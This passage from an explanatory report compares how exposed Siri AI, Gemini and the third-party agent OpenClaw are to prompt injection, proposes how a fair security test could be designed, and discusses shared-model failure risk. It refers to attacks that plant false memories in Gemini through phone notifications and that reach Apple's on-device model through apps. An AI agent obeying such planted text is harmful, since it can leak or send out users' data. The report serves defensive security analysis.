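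The same problem affects CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws. Rambo's finding has a CVE number, but SafeBreach lists none for the notification attack on Gemini. OpenClaw usually takes no action on reports of prompt injection alone. Counting CVE entries to compare the three products would therefore miss many of the attacks that matter most to users.

Security flaws can also take months to become public. Yair's findings were published more than nine months after Google received them, and Rambo's more than four months after Apple did. By early December, Siri AI had been out for less than three months, so even a serious flaw reported on the day of Siri AI's release might not be public yet.

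Apple is more closed in some parts of its system than in others. It invites researchers to inspect its Private Cloud Compute servers and pays them for the flaws they find. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw that earned Drinor Selmanaj $150,000. *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) reports that the flaw let an attacker write files with the system's highest privileges and redirect telemetry, the data a system sends about its own operation.

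This discovery counts in favour of Apple's openness, even though it adds to the company's count of known flaws. Outsiders know much less about how Siri decides when to ask for confirmation. In June, Scientific American noted that no independent researchers had tested the new Siri in real-world use.

The agents also differ in ways that have little to do with whether a platform is open:

- **Model:** An OpenClaw user can choose one of the most resistant models in Gray Swan's tests or one of the least resistant.
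- **Access:** Siri mostly calls actions that apps have declared, while OpenClaw can run almost any command on the user's computer. A successful attack on OpenClaw can therefore do more damage even if it is no easier to carry out.
- **Age:** Attackers have had most of a year to study OpenClaw's marketplace. Apple opened Siri AI to all developers only in early November, and ordinary users had to wait longer, as Antipov (2026), in *Apple открыла Siri AI всем разработчикам. Но простым пользователям придётся подождать*, reports.
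- **Number of users:** A popular agent attracts more criminals and more researchers. It can have more known victims than a less popular one and still be safer for each user.

### What a fair test would hold constant

Testers could find out whether the platform itself makes a difference by running the same model as a built-in agent and as a third-party agent on identical phones. Both agents would have the same tasks, messages, accounts and planted text. Attackers would have the same knowledge of each system, the same number of attempts and the same time to revise their attacks.

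Real people should answer the confirmation prompts, because an agent that asks constantly would look very safe if a simulated user refused every dangerous request. Testers should also measure how people's attention changes over a long session.

The results should include the damage from each successful attack as well as the share of legitimate tasks completed. Otherwise, an agent that reveals one calendar entry would score the same as one that sends out a whole mailbox.

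Limited access is itself a security measure, which complicates comparisons between agents. If testers give a third-party agent and Siri the same powers, they can compare the quality of the surrounding controls, but they will miss the benefit of a platform owner refusing certain powers to everyone. A second test should therefore use each product with its normal settings, which would show the risk users actually face but not explain its cause.

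The tests would also need to be large. If attacks succeeded 1 percent of the time on one platform and 2 percent on the other, testers would need about 2,300 independent attempts on each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Many phone studies have used 20 or fewer trials for each attack, which is enough to show that an attack can work but not to rank two fairly secure products.

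From August 2027, Google must give certified rivals in the EU the same access to Android phones that Gemini has. Researchers could then compare Gemini with rival agents on the same device, and possibly test one model as both the built-in agent and a rival. A similar comparison on the iPhone would need Apple's cooperation, because Siri AI has access there that other agents lack.

### One flaw on millions of devices

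Building a model into the operating system gives Apple one place to add protections, but it also creates what AppleInsider calls a central point of failure. A weakness in the shared model can affect every app that relies on it.

RSAC estimated that people had at least 200 million devices that could run Apple's on-device model by December 2025. Only those who also used an app that passed text to the model were at risk from RSAC's attack. RSAC roughly estimated their number at 100,000 to more than 1 million, based on App Store reviews and an assumption about how many customers write them. The number at risk from a similar flaw would grow as more apps adopted the model, even if the model stayed the same.

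A false memory planted in Gemini through a phone notification could also affect Gemini on the same person's tablet, computer and smart speaker, because its long-term memory belongs to the user's Google account.

A mixture of agents spreads risk differently than a single agent does. Suppose one assistant serves 200 million people and has a 10 percent chance each year of a flaw that affects them all. Alternatively, suppose ten unrelated assistants serve 20 million people each, and each has the same chance of a flaw that affects all its users. In both cases, flaws affect an average of 20 million people a year.

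With ten assistants, however, at least one has such a flaw in about 65 percent of years (1 − 0.9¹⁰), compared with 10 percent for the single assistant. Each flaw affects fewer people, and a flaw that affects all 200 million becomes extremely unlikely.

Real assistants can be built on related models, which weakens this benefit. According to Scientific American, Bloomberg has reported that Apple's largest Siri model derives from a specialised version of Gemini. An attack developed against Siri or Gemini might therefore be more likely to work against the other, even though Apple and Google control separate operating systems.

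The speed of repairs determines how long a widespread flaw stays dangerous. Google dealt with the notification attacks by improving a classifier. Apple shipped its protections for the on-device model in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, so people who kept an older version didn't get them.
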